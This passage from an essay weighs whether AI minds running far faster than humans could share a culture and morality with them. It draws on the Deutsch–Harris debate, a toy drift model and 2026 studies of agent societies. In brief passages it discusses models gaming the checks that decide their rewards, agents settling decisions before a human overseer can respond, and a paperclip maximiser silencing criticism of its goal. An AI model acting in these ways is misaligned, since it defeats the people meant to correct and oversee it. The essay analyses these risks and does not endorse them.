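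The teammate challenged quick agreement in some teams and drew in quiet members in others. Students whose teammate drew in quiet members rated their teamwork lower than the other students did at the start of the five weeks, and higher by the end. People may need weeks to get used to working with a new kind of partner, and five weeks would be 96 years for a mind at *s* = 1,000.

#### Understanding in time to decide

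*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing what happens when a person joins a society of agents. Relic is a system in which AI agents write software together and turn their repeated mistakes into rules. Once, after changes to shared code repeatedly caused failures, the agents adopted a rule requiring a reviewer to check such changes against a written specification and up-to-date tests. The researchers made 360 runs on ten software projects, using three models and four set-ups. Teams with the rule-making process fully met 19.8% of the sets of requirements, compared with 14.1% for matched teams without it.

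The rules also outlasted the agents that made them. In a separate experiment, new agents passed 25.4% of the tests with no inherited rules, 34.6% when they received the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

The researchers then added a person, who at first joined as an ordinary member and had to work out from the agents' records what was stuck, who was responsible and which evidence was current. In the second version, the person had an AI secretary but still saw most of the complexity. In the third, the person dealt mainly with the secretary, which summarised the work, passed on decisions that needed human judgment and produced the evidence on request.

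Four authors who had not helped design or build Relic or its interfaces tried the second and third versions. They consistently found the third easier to follow. But the agents kept working while a person read a summary or considered a decision, and sometimes another agent with enough authority settled the matter before the person answered.

Du and colleagues therefore distinguish a representation mismatch, in which people cannot easily make sense of what the agents are doing, from a temporal mismatch, in which people understand it but cannot decide at the agents' pace. The secretary greatly reduced the representation mismatch but left the temporal one in place. Deutsch's argument that any mind can in principle understand any other also leaves the temporal mismatch unresolved, since a mind could reach that understanding too late to take part.

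Pausing all the agents gave the person time to think, but doing so for every important decision would make an autonomous organisation keep stopping for its human operator. Sandberg describes a similar pressure on drone pilots, who become the slowest part of a fast system but will take the blame if it does something wrong. Du and colleagues suggest compromises, such as waiting only before irreversible steps or setting a deadline after which another authorised member may decide.

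The test is weak because it involved only four people, all colleagues of the designers, and the paper does not measure how often events overtook them. It also cannot separate the effect of speed from that of the number of agents, because several agents working at once can overtake a person even if none of them thinks quickly. Distinguishing representation mismatches from temporal ones is still useful because they have different remedies. Better explanations can help with a representation mismatch, but resolving a temporal one requires somebody to wait or give up a say.

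#### What a silence means

People also communicate by when they speak and how long they hesitate. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) studied this with The Mind, a cooperative card game. Two players hold cards numbered between 1 and 100 and must play all of them in ascending order without communicating. A player with a low card should play soon and a player with a high card should wait, so a long silence suggests that the other player's cards are high.

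The researchers tested 150 people, ten language models and three computer-use agents, which operate a screen in real time as a person would. Each played with simple programs that followed known strategies. One program waited half a second for every number between the last card played and its own lowest card. If it held a 60 after someone played a 20, it waited 20 seconds. Another used its partner's silence to keep updating the probability that its own card was lower, and played once that probability reached 85%. Some versions also adjusted to their partner's tempo, and one program played at random.

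People and the leading models both behaved most like the program that learned from silence, but people were better at adapting to a particular partner. With the two programs that adjusted their tempo, people made fewer errors in the last third of their cards than in the first. Their error rate fell from 18.8% to 12.6% with the program that used fixed waits, and from 14.6% to 10.7% with the one that learned from silence. GPT-6 Astra started with fewer errors but improved less, from 9.5% to 9.4% with the first program and from 10.0% to 7.2% with the second. The computer-use agents could match people's success rates but took much longer.

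The language models had no direct experience of time, so the researchers told them how much had passed and asked whether they wanted to play. Some seemed to respond more to how many times they had been asked than to how much time had passed.

Yang and colleagues did not test a large gap in speed, since no person played with an AI in these experiments and the programs kept to a human tempo. But their game can illustrate what such a gap would do. Suppose a person and a mind at *s* = 1,000 each wait half a second per number by their own sense of time. Where the person waits 20 seconds, the fast mind waits 20 milliseconds. It would play its whole hand before the person had moved, although both were following the same rule. It would also never see how long the person had meant to wait, so it could not learn the person's tempo, or what the person's silence meant, without first holding back.

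### Waiting without impatience

A machine need not feel impatience while it waits for a human to reply, and a program paused between messages presumably feels nothing at all. Waiting might then have no drawback for it except some idle hardware.

While one mind is paused, another could use its processors. The paused mind would then pay only for its memory, which Hanson estimates is a small part of an emulation's cost except at extremely low speeds. If minds shared hardware this way, as Licklider's users shared a computer, about the same total amount of thinking would get done.

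A machine can behave impatiently without feeling impatient. In Yang and colleagues' game, the program that learned from silence represented impatience as a number, which set how sharply it expected a player's readiness to play to rise over time. Designers could make a machine more or less impatient, and competition between companies might favour more impatient ones.

Waiting also takes time a machine could spend on other work, even if the machine never gets impatient. Sandberg points out that as work gets faster, people can do more with any given interval, so wasting it matters more. A mind at *s* = 1,000 that waits a minute for a person gives up 17 hours of work on its own projects. It falls that far behind a rival that keeps working, but not behind one that also waits. Even a machine with no impatience could therefore be willing to wait for people only while it believed that other machines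 were waiting too.

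## Whether the faster group's culture drifts away

A fast mind that does not wait for people will spend most of its time with other fast minds. Harris thought this could pull the two groups apart even if they began with the same values and were equally clever. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A culture changes with the amount of thinking and talking its members do, not with the number of clock years that pass.
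2. Fast minds do more thinking and talking in a clock year than people do.
3. People can join in only at their own pace.
4. Differences therefore build up faster than contact removes them.

Languages illustrate the first step. English, Russian and Hindi all grew out of one language spoken roughly 6,000 years ago. The second step follows from the definition of a speedup factor, as long as the machines keep running. Minds at *s* = 1,000 would live through 6,000 years in six years of clock time, and minds at *s* = 1,000,000 in a little over two days.

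But time to think does not always change a culture. Deutsch himself told Harris that for most of our species' existence people thought, suffered and wanted things, yet improved so little that tools made 10,000 years apart can look the same. On that record, Harris's teenagers might make the same tools for all of their 19,200 years. Nobody expects this of machines built by a society that prizes new ideas. Still, the amount of change in a subjective year can vary enormously, and we can't infer it from how fast a mind runs.

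The third step holds for conversation but not for reading. A fast mind has to wait for a person's reply, but it can read and reread everything people have already written at its own pace, though it might not choose to.

### Messages slower than thought

Fast minds might also drift away from one another. According to an argument sometimes called subjective relativity, this depends on how long a message takes compared with a thought. When messages are slow relative to thought, each group develops new ideas and habits faster than it can pass them on, so dialects become languages and one culture splits into several. Cultures tend to merge when messages are quick. A neuron can fire about once a millisecond, so in the table the shortest step of human thought is one millisecond, and the step is proportionally shorter for faster minds.

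| Who is in contact | Delay | Delay divided by the shortest step of thought |
|---|---|---|
| People, by messenger across a continent | a month or more | over 2 billion |
| People, by internet across the world | 0.2–0.3 seconds | 200–300 |
| Minds at *s* = 1,000,000, by the same internet | 0.2–0.3 seconds | 200–300 million |
| Minds at *s* = 1,000,000,000, by the same internet | 0.2–0.3 seconds | 200–300 billion |

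On this view, human cultures split apart for most of history and have only recently begun to merge, because easy long-distance contact is so new. Minds sped up a million times would return to conditions like those before the telegraph, since a message across the world would seem to them as slow as a letter that takes two or three days. At a billion times human speed, the message would seem to take six to nine years, and a single civilisation would presumably split into a great many.

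*Henson On Ems*, a post on Hanson's blog, discusses a precise prediction of this kind by the engineer Keith Henson. Henson allowed two subjective seconds for a message and its answer, so at *s* = 1,000,000 members of a community could live no more than 300 metres apart. He imagined communities of nearly 30 million uploaded people each, sunk in the ocean to keep cool. Hanson replied that the distance at which people can talk without delay has never much affected the size of cultures. People kept up integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and many separate cultures survive today although almost anyone can phone anyone else.

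Hanson's argument seems stronger. If weeks of communication delay did not always break up a culture, two or three days should not break up a society of fast minds on Earth, though several years might. The ratio measures only how hard it is to talk, and a culture's unity also depends on other things.

A fast mind would probably wait longer for a reply from a person in the same room than from a machine on the other side of the world. At *s* = 1,000,000, the fast mind would experience a person's one-minute reply time as 1.9 years, while the wait for the machine could feel like only days.

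### A toy model of drift

Some simple arithmetic shows how speed, contact and the rate of change trade off against one another. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose we measure the gap between two cultures in years, where one year is the difference that a human society would build up in a year without contact. Let *v* be the amount of change per subjective year, so that *v* = 1 for minds whose culture changes as fast as ours. Let *c* be the share of the existing gap that contact removes per clock year. In one clock year, drift then adds *s* × *v* to the gap and contact takes away *c* × gap. The gap stops growing when these are equal, which happens at

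gap = *s* × *v* / *c*

The value of *c* can be more than 1. If *c* is 12, for example, contact is fast enough to remove the equivalent of the whole gap every month.

| | *s* = 10 | *s* = 1,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate of change, modest contact (*v* = 1, *c* = 0.5) | 20 years | 2,000 years | 2 million years |
| Ten times as much contact (*v* = 1, *c* = 5) | 2 years | 200 years | 200,000 years |
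| A culture that changes a hundred times more slowly (*v* = 0.01, *c* = 0.5) | 10 weeks | 20 years | 20,000 years |

A gap of 20 years is smaller than the one between most parents and their children, and families usually cope. Holding the gap at 20 years when *s* = 1,000 and *v* = 1 would require *c* = 50, which means contact would have to remove the equivalent of the whole gap about once a week. At *s* = 1,000,000, it would have to do so every ten and a half minutes.

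If artificial minds went through twenty years of cultural change in ten minutes, people could not learn the new culture in that time. The machines would have to do nearly all the adjusting, perhaps by returning repeatedly to human books and habits. They could do this quickly, but they would give up almost everything they had developed in the meantime, and they might reasonably question whether they should.

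Slowing the machines down works as well as making their culture more conservative, since halving either *s* or *v* halves the gap. But a machine that slows down falls behind its rivals, as does one that waits for replies.

The model assumes that contact narrows the gap by more when the groups are further apart. This may be optimistic, since people who have drifted far apart may find it harder to learn from each other. If contact could remove at most a fixed amount, *k*, per clock year, because people can take in only so much, the gap would grow for ever once *s* × *v* was greater than *k*. Harris's fear seems closer to this version.

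The model overstates drift by assuming that all change leads in the same direction. If each year's change went in a random direction, many changes would cancel out, and a culture's distance from its starting point would grow only with the square root of time. A million years of thought would then take it about as far as a thousand years of steady change. If a culture kept returning to the same few ideas, its distance from ours would have a limit, however fast its members thought.

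### Deutsch's reply: keeping up

Deutsch answered Harris that before the teenagers have done 20,000 years of thinking, they will have done just one. He assumes that they began with our culture and wished us well, so at that point the gap is small and they will want to take us along. If their new ideas are better than ours, we can adopt them, and if not, we can argue the teenagers out of them. He concludes that only hardware could drive the groups apart, by letting one of them think too fast for the other to follow.

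Harris objected that the whole process might take minutes or hours. Deutsch replied that technology to do it in years would come before technology to do it in minutes, and that people could use the same technology to extend their brains. In the toy model, he expects human speed to rise along with machine speed, so the ratio between them is what matters. If machines ran at *s* = 1,000 and people with extended brains ran at *s* = 500, the machines would be only twice as fast.

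Harris answered that the brain add-ons might come too late. Building a superhuman AI might be easier than decoding the brain well enough to connect anything to it. We might even need the AI to tell us how to make the connection. By then its goals could already differ from ours in ways too small for anyone to have noticed.

Deutsch thought this order of events rather implausible, but recent experience favours Harris. OpenAI could speed up a model by running it on different chips, and nobody can do that with a brain. Deutsch is right that a year of thought comes before 20,000 years of it, though at *s* = 1,000,000 that year passes in 32 seconds, and somebody has to notice when it is up. His reply works well if speeds rise gradually and people check for differences at each stage, but they may miss most of the stages if a company can multiply the speed of its machines overnight.

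In a later interview (*David Deutsch*), Deutsch again held that people could use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking. Patel, the interviewer, doubted that anyone could expand a human brain's speed and memory so easily. Deutsch's claim is about what the laws of computation allow, but a shared culture would also require people to have the technology at the right time and enough of them to want it.

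Lack of motivation may keep people from following machine culture, even if they could follow it in principle. Deutsch told Patel about relatives who had to migrate to a very alien place and quickly learned languages they had never expected or wished to speak. He also mentioned a man who says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it, although nothing about his brain stops him.

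If some people extended their brains and others didn't, those who did might keep up with the machines but drift away from everyone else.

Deutsch also had an answer for the case where people do fall behind. He asked Harris to imagine that nobody invented AI for 20,000 years and human culture went on evolving. Our descendants' values would presumably look alien to us, perhaps horrible, just as some of ours would have horrified people 20,000 years ago. A fast culture would only bring us those values sooner. Harris thought this would be worse, because we would still be here. Nobody has to live under the laws of their remote descendants, but people living alongside a fast culture could become subject to rules that had gone through 20,000 years' worth of change in a week. Deutsch's comparison may show that an alien culture need not be bad, but it does not show that we would share a culture with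 it.

### The cheela of *Dragon's Egg*

Robert Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980) is about a meeting between people and minds a million times faster. The cheela, creatures the size of sesame seeds, live on the surface of a neutron star, the tiny, extremely dense remains of an exploded star. They run on nuclear reactions instead of chemical ones, and a typical life lasts about 40 minutes. Their whole history, from the invention of farming to spaceflight, takes place in about a month of 2050 while a human expedition watches from orbit.

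At first the humans affect cheela culture without meaning to. The cheela worship the spacecraft as a god and develop writing from their records of how its satellites move. The humans then notice a large, regular structure on the surface, an arena for worshippers, and send simple pictures by laser. A reply gets through about 70 minutes after the first message, which is about 130 years for the cheela. Since the two sides can't hold a conversation, the humans send parts of the ship's library for the cheela to read.

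About twelve and a half hours after that first reply, the cheela begin experiments in controlling gravity, and two hours later they visit the ship. Having overtaken their human teachers, they decide not to hand over their technology, because it would stunt humanity's own development, but they leave clues in places that people will find hard to reach. The two peoples last speak less than a day after the first message, or nearly 2,700 years later by cheela reckoning, and then go their separate ways.

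Forward's novel *Dragon's Egg* illustrates which outcomes could occur together, though it isn't evidence of what fast minds would do, because Forward invented their behavior. The cheela remain kind to humans, whom they affectionately call the Slow Ones, so a huge difference in speed and a large cultural gap do not have to end in hostility. Yet the two peoples do not become one society. They never agree on common rules, and the cheela decide by themselves what is good for humanity.

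The parting is also easy in the novel because the two sides hardly compete. The cheela need gravity that would kill a human. AGIs on Earth would share electricity, land and courts with people, who could not fly home as the novel's humans can. But an AGI trained on human writing would have one advantage, because it would learn from human books from the start, whereas the cheela had thousands of years of their own history before they read one.

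### How much AI agents change one another

Language models now talk to one another in large numbers, so researchers can watch conventions form and see how much individual agents change. These experiments provide little evidence about *s* but some about *v*.

#### Conventions that settle and stay

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and none knew it belonged to a larger group.

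With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15, and the fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. No one had told the agents to agree on anything beyond the current game.

Once a group had settled on a letter, it usually kept that letter indefinitely, so further games after round 15 would usually have made no difference. This counts against a simple form of the drift argument, in which more interaction always means more change. A faster group would have reached its convention sooner and then kept it.

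Groups of agents favoured particular letters even when individual agents, tested alone, had no measurable preference. With one model and a choice between Q and M, agents with no memories picked M 50.8% of the time, consistent with chance. By their third game, agents picked M 56.3% of the time, and the preference then reinforced itself. Testing a single AGI would therefore not reliably predict what a society of them would settle on.

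Ashery and colleagues also added agents who always used the rival letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In one model, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents. In earlier experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

The stubborn agents in the experiment played as often as everyone else. People who made up a quarter of a society, but took part in one exchange for every thousand among machines, would have far less than a quarter of the influence, so a stubborn minority of humans might not be able to hold a mixed society to human norms. The letters in the experiment were also arbitrary, and agents always gained by matching. Norms that leave a temptation to cheat might be less stable.

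#### A social network for machines

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site for AI agents. They post in topical forums, comment and vote, and people can only watch. If talking to one another were enough to change machine minds, the change should be visible there.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found very little socialization among AI agents. They compared each active agent's earlier and later posts and found that these differed only modestly, and in no common direction. Agents' posts moved no closer to the kind that had won them votes than they would have if the votes had been shuffled at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's own later posts more like it either, so the agents seemed to have little influence on one another.

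*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 148,000 agents over the site's first month and found more change. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between what agents wrote and their own stated personas fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. After an agent's most popular post, its writing also tended to move further from its persona. But the change is small, and even the first-day similarity was close to the 0.491 typical of posts paired at random with other agents' personas, so the personas had never described the agents very well.

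The same study found signs of norms. It used a language model to look for recognisable patterns of posting, and found at least one in 130 of 189 forums. On 9 February, automated posts about a trading token made up 96% of everything on the site. Feng and colleagues counted 305 complaints among 886 posts discussing the flood, some of them in forums it had never reached. Disapproval is part of what makes a rule a norm in Bicchieri's sense, but the agents were trained on human writing and may have been repeating how people complain about spam.

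A longer study shows how a group's culture can change without its individual members changing. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed about 179,000 agents on Moltbook for 100 days and examined 42 forums closely. A measure of how much the forums' vocabularies differed rose by 34%, yet long-standing members did not come to write more like the rest of their forum. Instead, newcomers tended to join forums where agents already wrote as they did, and those who fitted in stayed active for longer.

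So *v* can be above zero for a society even when it is close to zero for every mind in it. Deutsch's reply relies on persuading individuals, but persuading existing agents may not do much good if machine cultures change mainly because some agents arrive and others leave. People would then need some say over which agents take part.

These agents may not have been able to learn from one another in any lasting way. Li, Han and colleagues say that the agents do not seem to have explicit memories of their own lives, but Li, Li and Zhou list the site among those whose agents have memory. The agents also interacted little. In the first month, about two-thirds of posts got no comments, and only 0.5% of conversations got as far as a reply to a reply.

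In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave agents memory. They built about 1,200 personas from real answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about religion, work, family and politics. The agents held about 4,000 conversations on subjects such as retirement ages and water limits for farmers. After each conversation, the system summarized what had happened and how it might have affected the agent's values, and the agent carried that summary into its later conversations.

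Depending on the model, only 2% to 7% of the personas drifted substantially, but more than half failed to express their assigned values from the outset. Deutsch assumes that AGIs would begin as members of our culture, and this result suggests that instilling that culture at the start may need as much attention as preventing drift. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small version of Gemma, all much weaker than the best of late 2026, so newer models may take on assigned values better.

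#### Places that conversations end up

When models do change over a long exchange, they tend to head somewhere in particular. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of 50 steps, with a fresh copy of the model rewriting the text at each step. They tracked how rude, cheerful, difficult and long the texts were. For each property, they fitted a straight line,

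final value = *a* + *b* × initial value

where *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0, the starting text leaves no trace, and if it is 1, the starting text still matters fully. When *b* lies between them, running chain after chain brings the text ever closer to *a* / (1 − *b*), which the researchers call an attractor.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor, a level toward which the texts drifted. Attractors were stronger when the instructions left more freedom, as in continuing a text rather than rephrasing it. Rudeness vanished almost at once. These are surface features of writing and very different from norms, but the results fit the version of the toy model in which the gap has an upper limit. Running the chains a million times faster would bring the texts to the same attractors sooner.

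Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found something similar in 20-turn debates on controversial subjects. When two copies of a model debated each other, they ended in a region of style and content typical of that model, and repeated runs returned to it. Different models pulled each other towards their own regions, but not equally. Claude Haiku shifted its partners a good deal but changed little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily.

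Even if the gap between the two cultures has a limit, it could still grow large. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's report that when copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, more than 90% of conversations went from philosophy to mutual thanks, and then to symbols with hardly any words. The company called this "spiritual bliss". The end point was predictable and apparently harmless, but few people would feel at home there. Models also influence each other unequally, which raises the question of whether a person or a fast machine would have more influence in a conversation between them.

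### Whether a model with fixed weights can drift

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and in most of today's systems they don't change between releases. Strictly speaking, such a model has a *v* of zero. Its views can shift during a conversation, but the shift ends with the conversation because each new copy starts from the same weights. A copy that had talked for 20,000 years could not pass on what it had learned unless it wrote it down.

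Agents do write things down, however, as the software agents in Du and colleagues' study did with their rules. A group with fixed weights and a growing set of notes could develop its own customs, much as people with the same genes have developed many cultures. People can read the notes, but a fast group could write them far faster than anyone could read them. If the attractors in the telephone game are any guide, the agents' weights would also keep pulling them back towards familiar habits.

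Machine-made customs can also pass into the next model's weights if developers train it on what earlier agents wrote. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes an attempt to study this directly by training language models on text from Moltbook and comparing them with models trained on the same amount of human writing.

The developer sets the pace of this kind of drift. If a company releases a model every six months, the weights change twice a year, whatever the value of *s*. At *s* = 1,000, a copy could think for 500 years between releases without any lasting change to its weights. The company could use those six months to compare the new model with the old one and check whether its values had changed. Deutsch's reply depends on roughly this kind of check at each step.

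Harris's teenagers have no such pauses, because they learn continuously. An AGI would presumably have to learn too, either by updating its weights or by keeping notes. If it kept updating its weights at *s* = 1,000,000, it would get through a human lifetime of learning in about 40 minutes, as the cheela do.

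## Whether error correction can produce a shared morality

A mind that never stopped learning would revise its ideas of right and wrong along with all its others. Deutsch finds this reassuring because he expects humans and AGIs to improve their moral ideas in the same way, by looking for mistakes in them. He thinks both would therefore want to keep criticism possible, even if they disagreed about much else.

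### From guessing to a shared norm

Deutsch gave part of this argument to Harris and part in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), an essay on how to think about AGIs and how to treat them. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Any mind that can create explanations does so by guessing and then criticising its guesses.
2. Moral ideas are knowledge of this kind, so a mind can improve them in the same way.
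3. An AGI would start with the moral ideas of the culture that raised it.
4. Nobody has the final truth about morality, so anyone may be wrong in ways they can't yet see.
5. Protecting the means of correcting errors therefore matters more than protecting any particular moral belief.

No step depends on how fast a mind thinks, so if the argument works, fast and slow minds should share at least the norm in step 5.

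Deutsch first argues that nobody can imitate complicated new behaviour without guessing what each part of it is for. A child watching an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling, for example, has to guess the purpose of each action. Most guesses are wrong at first, so the child also needs a way to find out which ones to drop. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people learn languages and make discoveries by the same process, and that anything else that thinks would have to use it too. He calls all thinking things people.

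Deutsch told Harris that morality does not rest on inborn wants that no argument could change. People are born with likes and dislikes but start changing them almost at once, and some adults choose never to have sex. His favourite example is parachuting, in which people turn an inborn fear of heights into fun because they know the parachute will probably save them.

Deutsch concludes that institutions that suppress the growth of moral knowledge are immoral, because nobody has the final moral truth that might justify stopping people from questioning it. He thinks this is enough to condemn slavery, even without assuming that all humans are equal. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill similarly warned that if we made today's best guesses permanent, we might build in errors that we cannot yet see.

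But the argument doesn't show that minds with the same norm would belong to the same society. Two countries can both protect a free press without letting each other's citizens vote. Fast minds could likewise protect criticism among themselves and ignore ours. To share a society with us, they would need some reason to want criticism from people in particular.

Deutsch would try to close the gap through upbringing. He compares creating an AGI to raising a child, and says that AGIs should have full human rights and the same cultural membership as humans. This would give AGIs a say in human arguments, but would not ensure that humans had a say in arguments among AGIs.

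### Popper's question about rulers

Popper made a similar argument about governments. He wanted to replace the traditional question of who should rule with the question of how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage (NZ Skeptics, *Popper's Theory of Democracy*, 2023).

Popper (1987), in *On the Theory of Democracy*, classified states by whether people can get rid of their government without bloodshed, and he thought it hardly mattered what we call the two kinds. He denied that the people rule anywhere, because governments always do. But a government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content.

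The test suits a mixed society because it does not depend on the rulers' values, intelligence or speed. People would need to notice when a fast government was treating them badly and be able to dismiss it, but they would not need to share its morality or follow its reasoning, just as most voters do not follow the details of a budget.

Even so, a government at *s* = 1,000 would have thousands of years of its own time between elections to do damage or prepare for the vote. AGIs might also work as officials instead of governing, and Popper thought voters could hold officials to account only with difficulty, if at all.

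Dismissal also requires people to know whom to dismiss. Popper disliked proportional representation partly because it tends to produce coalitions, in which no party is fully responsible for what the government does. Deutsch similarly complained to Patel that America's checks and balances spread responsibility so widely that nobody is ever to blame. It could be even harder to hold anyone responsible for a decision made by 10,000 agents in an afternoon, though people could always dismiss the company that ran them.

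Another reason for caution is that few human societies seem to have protected criticism, even if every thinking mind has good reason to do so. Deutsch told Harris that several societies tried to establish a tradition of criticism, but that every attempt failed except the European Enlightenment. Before that, people lived through hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis. Deutsch blames the way ideas spread, which favours customs that people copy exactly, and so favours cultures that suppress new ideas.

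Fast minds could get stuck in the same way. At *s* = 1,000,000, 300,000 years of stasis would take less than four months of clock time. In his essay, Deutsch considers trying to evolve AGIs in a simulated world, and admits that we wouldn't know how to prevent a static culture from evolving there.

### Whether a clever mind could keep a stupid goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make as many paper clips as possible, and uses everything it can reach as raw material, including us. Such a machine could keep correcting its factual mistakes, such as those about metallurgy, without ever concluding that its goal was wrong.

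In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that goals are separate from intelligence, an idea he traced back to the philosopher David Hume. He asked Deutsch why a powerful computer should care whether it was a slave. Deutsch replied that a machine that never questioned its orders would not be general, because a creative mind cannot also be obedient.

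His example was uranium. In 1900, nobody would have suggested the uranium atom as a way to supply electricity in 2000. A machine built that year to solve the problem, but unable to think about uranium, would never have invented nuclear power. We can't tell in advance which ideas a problem will need, so any limit on what a machine may think could eventually keep it from solving one.

Pinker accepted this for knowledge but asked why it should hold for goals, since a thermostat works towards a set temperature without ever changing it. Deutsch answered that a creative system always has conflicting goals. Someone looking for new sources of electricity has to choose between steam, chemistry and sunlight. They need values to make that choice, and those values must also be open to change.

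Pinker seems to have the stronger argument here. An engineer who gives up on steam and turns to sunlight has changed the means but still wants electricity. Deutsch's parachutists show that minds can revise even very deep wants, but not that every intelligent mind must. That stronger conclusion depends on his further claim that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel makes that person worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. This may well be true, but a mind with that handicap that thinks a million times faster than a human might achieve a great deal before the handicap showed.

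The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Deutsch agreed with Harris that we could build a paper-clip maximiser if we were stupid enough. He thinks our culture has ways of preventing this, though imperfect ones.

A machine like that would follow only half of the norm in step 5. It would welcome criticism of its factories, since that would help it make more paper clips, but it would have strong reason to silence criticism of its goal of making them.

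If Deutsch is right that an AGI could revise any of its goals, he faces a different problem, because the AGI would be free to give up good goals as well as bad ones. Step 3 therefore guarantees only the morality an AGI starts with. The philosophers Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue in Blackman's podcast episode *Existentialist Risk* that an AGI would have the freedom to reject whatever values we gave it. Deutsch himself says something similar, that without running an AGI, no one can prove from its starting state what it will never think.

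Deutsch answers that humans have the same freedom and mostly turn out well. In Walker's dialogue, he guessed that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and hoped that we could do better with AGIs. If the danger comes from a bad upbringing, speed should make little difference to this figure. But if a mind can go wrong at any time, the risk depends on the total time that minds live through. At *s* = 1,000,000, an 80-year life takes 42 minutes, so 10,000 minds would live 100 million lifetimes in about ten months.

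### Learning a culture without joining it

Step 3 relies on Deutsch's point that an AGI's makers have no other culture to give it. Today's language models are evidence for his point, at least with regard to knowledge. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that these models are extremely good at understanding ideas such as kindness, honour and justice, because human writing is full of them. He thinks this makes it much easier to give AIs the values we want than if we had to copy the human brain's inborn reward system.

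A mind can understand a value without holding it, as a historian can explain the code of duelling without approving of it. Experiments with language models have given mixed results. The agents on Moltbook complained about spam much as people would, but more than half of the personas in Atif and colleagues' study failed to express their assigned values from the start. Neither result is strong evidence, because the complaints may have been imitation, and a model that plays an assigned character badly may still have steady values of its own. A better test would give a model a task that it could finish only by acting against the value being tested.

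Human culture also contains much that we would not want a machine to adopt. Deutsch points out that people once considered it honourable to beat children bloody for disobedience, before that to own slaves, and before that to burn people to death for their beliefs while the public applauded. A model trained on human writing learns about these practices, along with the arguments that helped to end them. Deutsch is counting on AGIs to inherit the habit of criticism as well as the customs.

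Deutsch writes that a stream of rewards and punishments from outside would be poison to an AGI, as it is to creative thought in humans. By that standard, today's methods are a poor way to pass on values, because developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. David Dalrymple, who used to work mainly on mathematical proofs of AI safety, has a more practical worry about this method. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he discusses whether AIs can resist the corrupting incentives that arise when they can game the checks that decide their rewards. A model might therefore learn decent values from the text it is trained on and then lose them during reinforcement learning.

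Deutsch could answer that today's models aren't AGIs and don't think in his sense of the word, so their failures tell us little about how an AGI would turn out. If that is right, their successes also tell us little about it.

### Whether criticism leads everyone to the same place

Two walkers in thick fog who always go uphill can end up on different mountains. Deutsch told Harris that if height stood for happiness, you could be moderately happy on the highest mountain in Britain and not know that Everest exists. Harris, who had used the same metaphor in a book, added that there are many peaks.

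Error correction might not bring fast and slow minds together. If each group makes only changes that look like improvements, both could do so without a mistake and still end up with very different moralities. A group stuck with a worse morality might have to accept things getting worse for a while before it could reach a better one. The agents in Ashery and colleagues' naming game similarly settled on an arbitrary letter and stayed with it.

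One argument for convergence is that people may reach even an unlikely outcome if enough of them aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people designed them on purpose. But aircraft designers agreed about what flying was and could tell when a design failed, whereas it is harder to agree on what counts as a moral failure.

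Harris told Deutsch that he had asked a bioethicist to imagine a culture that removed the eyes of every third child. She said that if their reason were religious, you could never say they were wrong. She and Harris thought at the same speed and in the same language, yet neither persuaded the other. Deutsch responds to this sort of relativism by saying that moral arguments do not have to be proofs. We can't deduce from the facts how people should live, but facts can help explain why one way of living is worse than another. Moral progress is therefore possible, though there is no guarantee that everybody will follow the explanation.

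Deutsch's argument may not require humans and AGIs to reach a shared morality. In Walker's dialogue, he recalled that opponents of democracy once had a seemingly decisive argument, that 51% of voters would tax the other 49% into starvation. Nothing like that happened. Open societies hold together despite permanent disagreement because they have "traditions of criticism", a phrase of Popper's that Deutsch admits sounds like a contradiction. Humans and AGIs might live together in the same way. But even with a norm of protecting criticism, they would still have to settle questions such as how to divide the electricity.

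### Criticism at a million times human speed

Even if Deutsch is right about all of this, and the fast minds are open to argument and wish us well, people could still be unable to take part in correcting errors.

British campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade in 1787, and in 1833 Parliament passed the act that ended slavery in most of the empire. A moral argument that took the same 46 years in subjective time would be over in 17 days at *s* = 1,000, and in 24 minutes at *s* = 1,000,000. In one way this would be wonderful, because fast minds might recognise and correct a terrible injustice before most people had heard of it.

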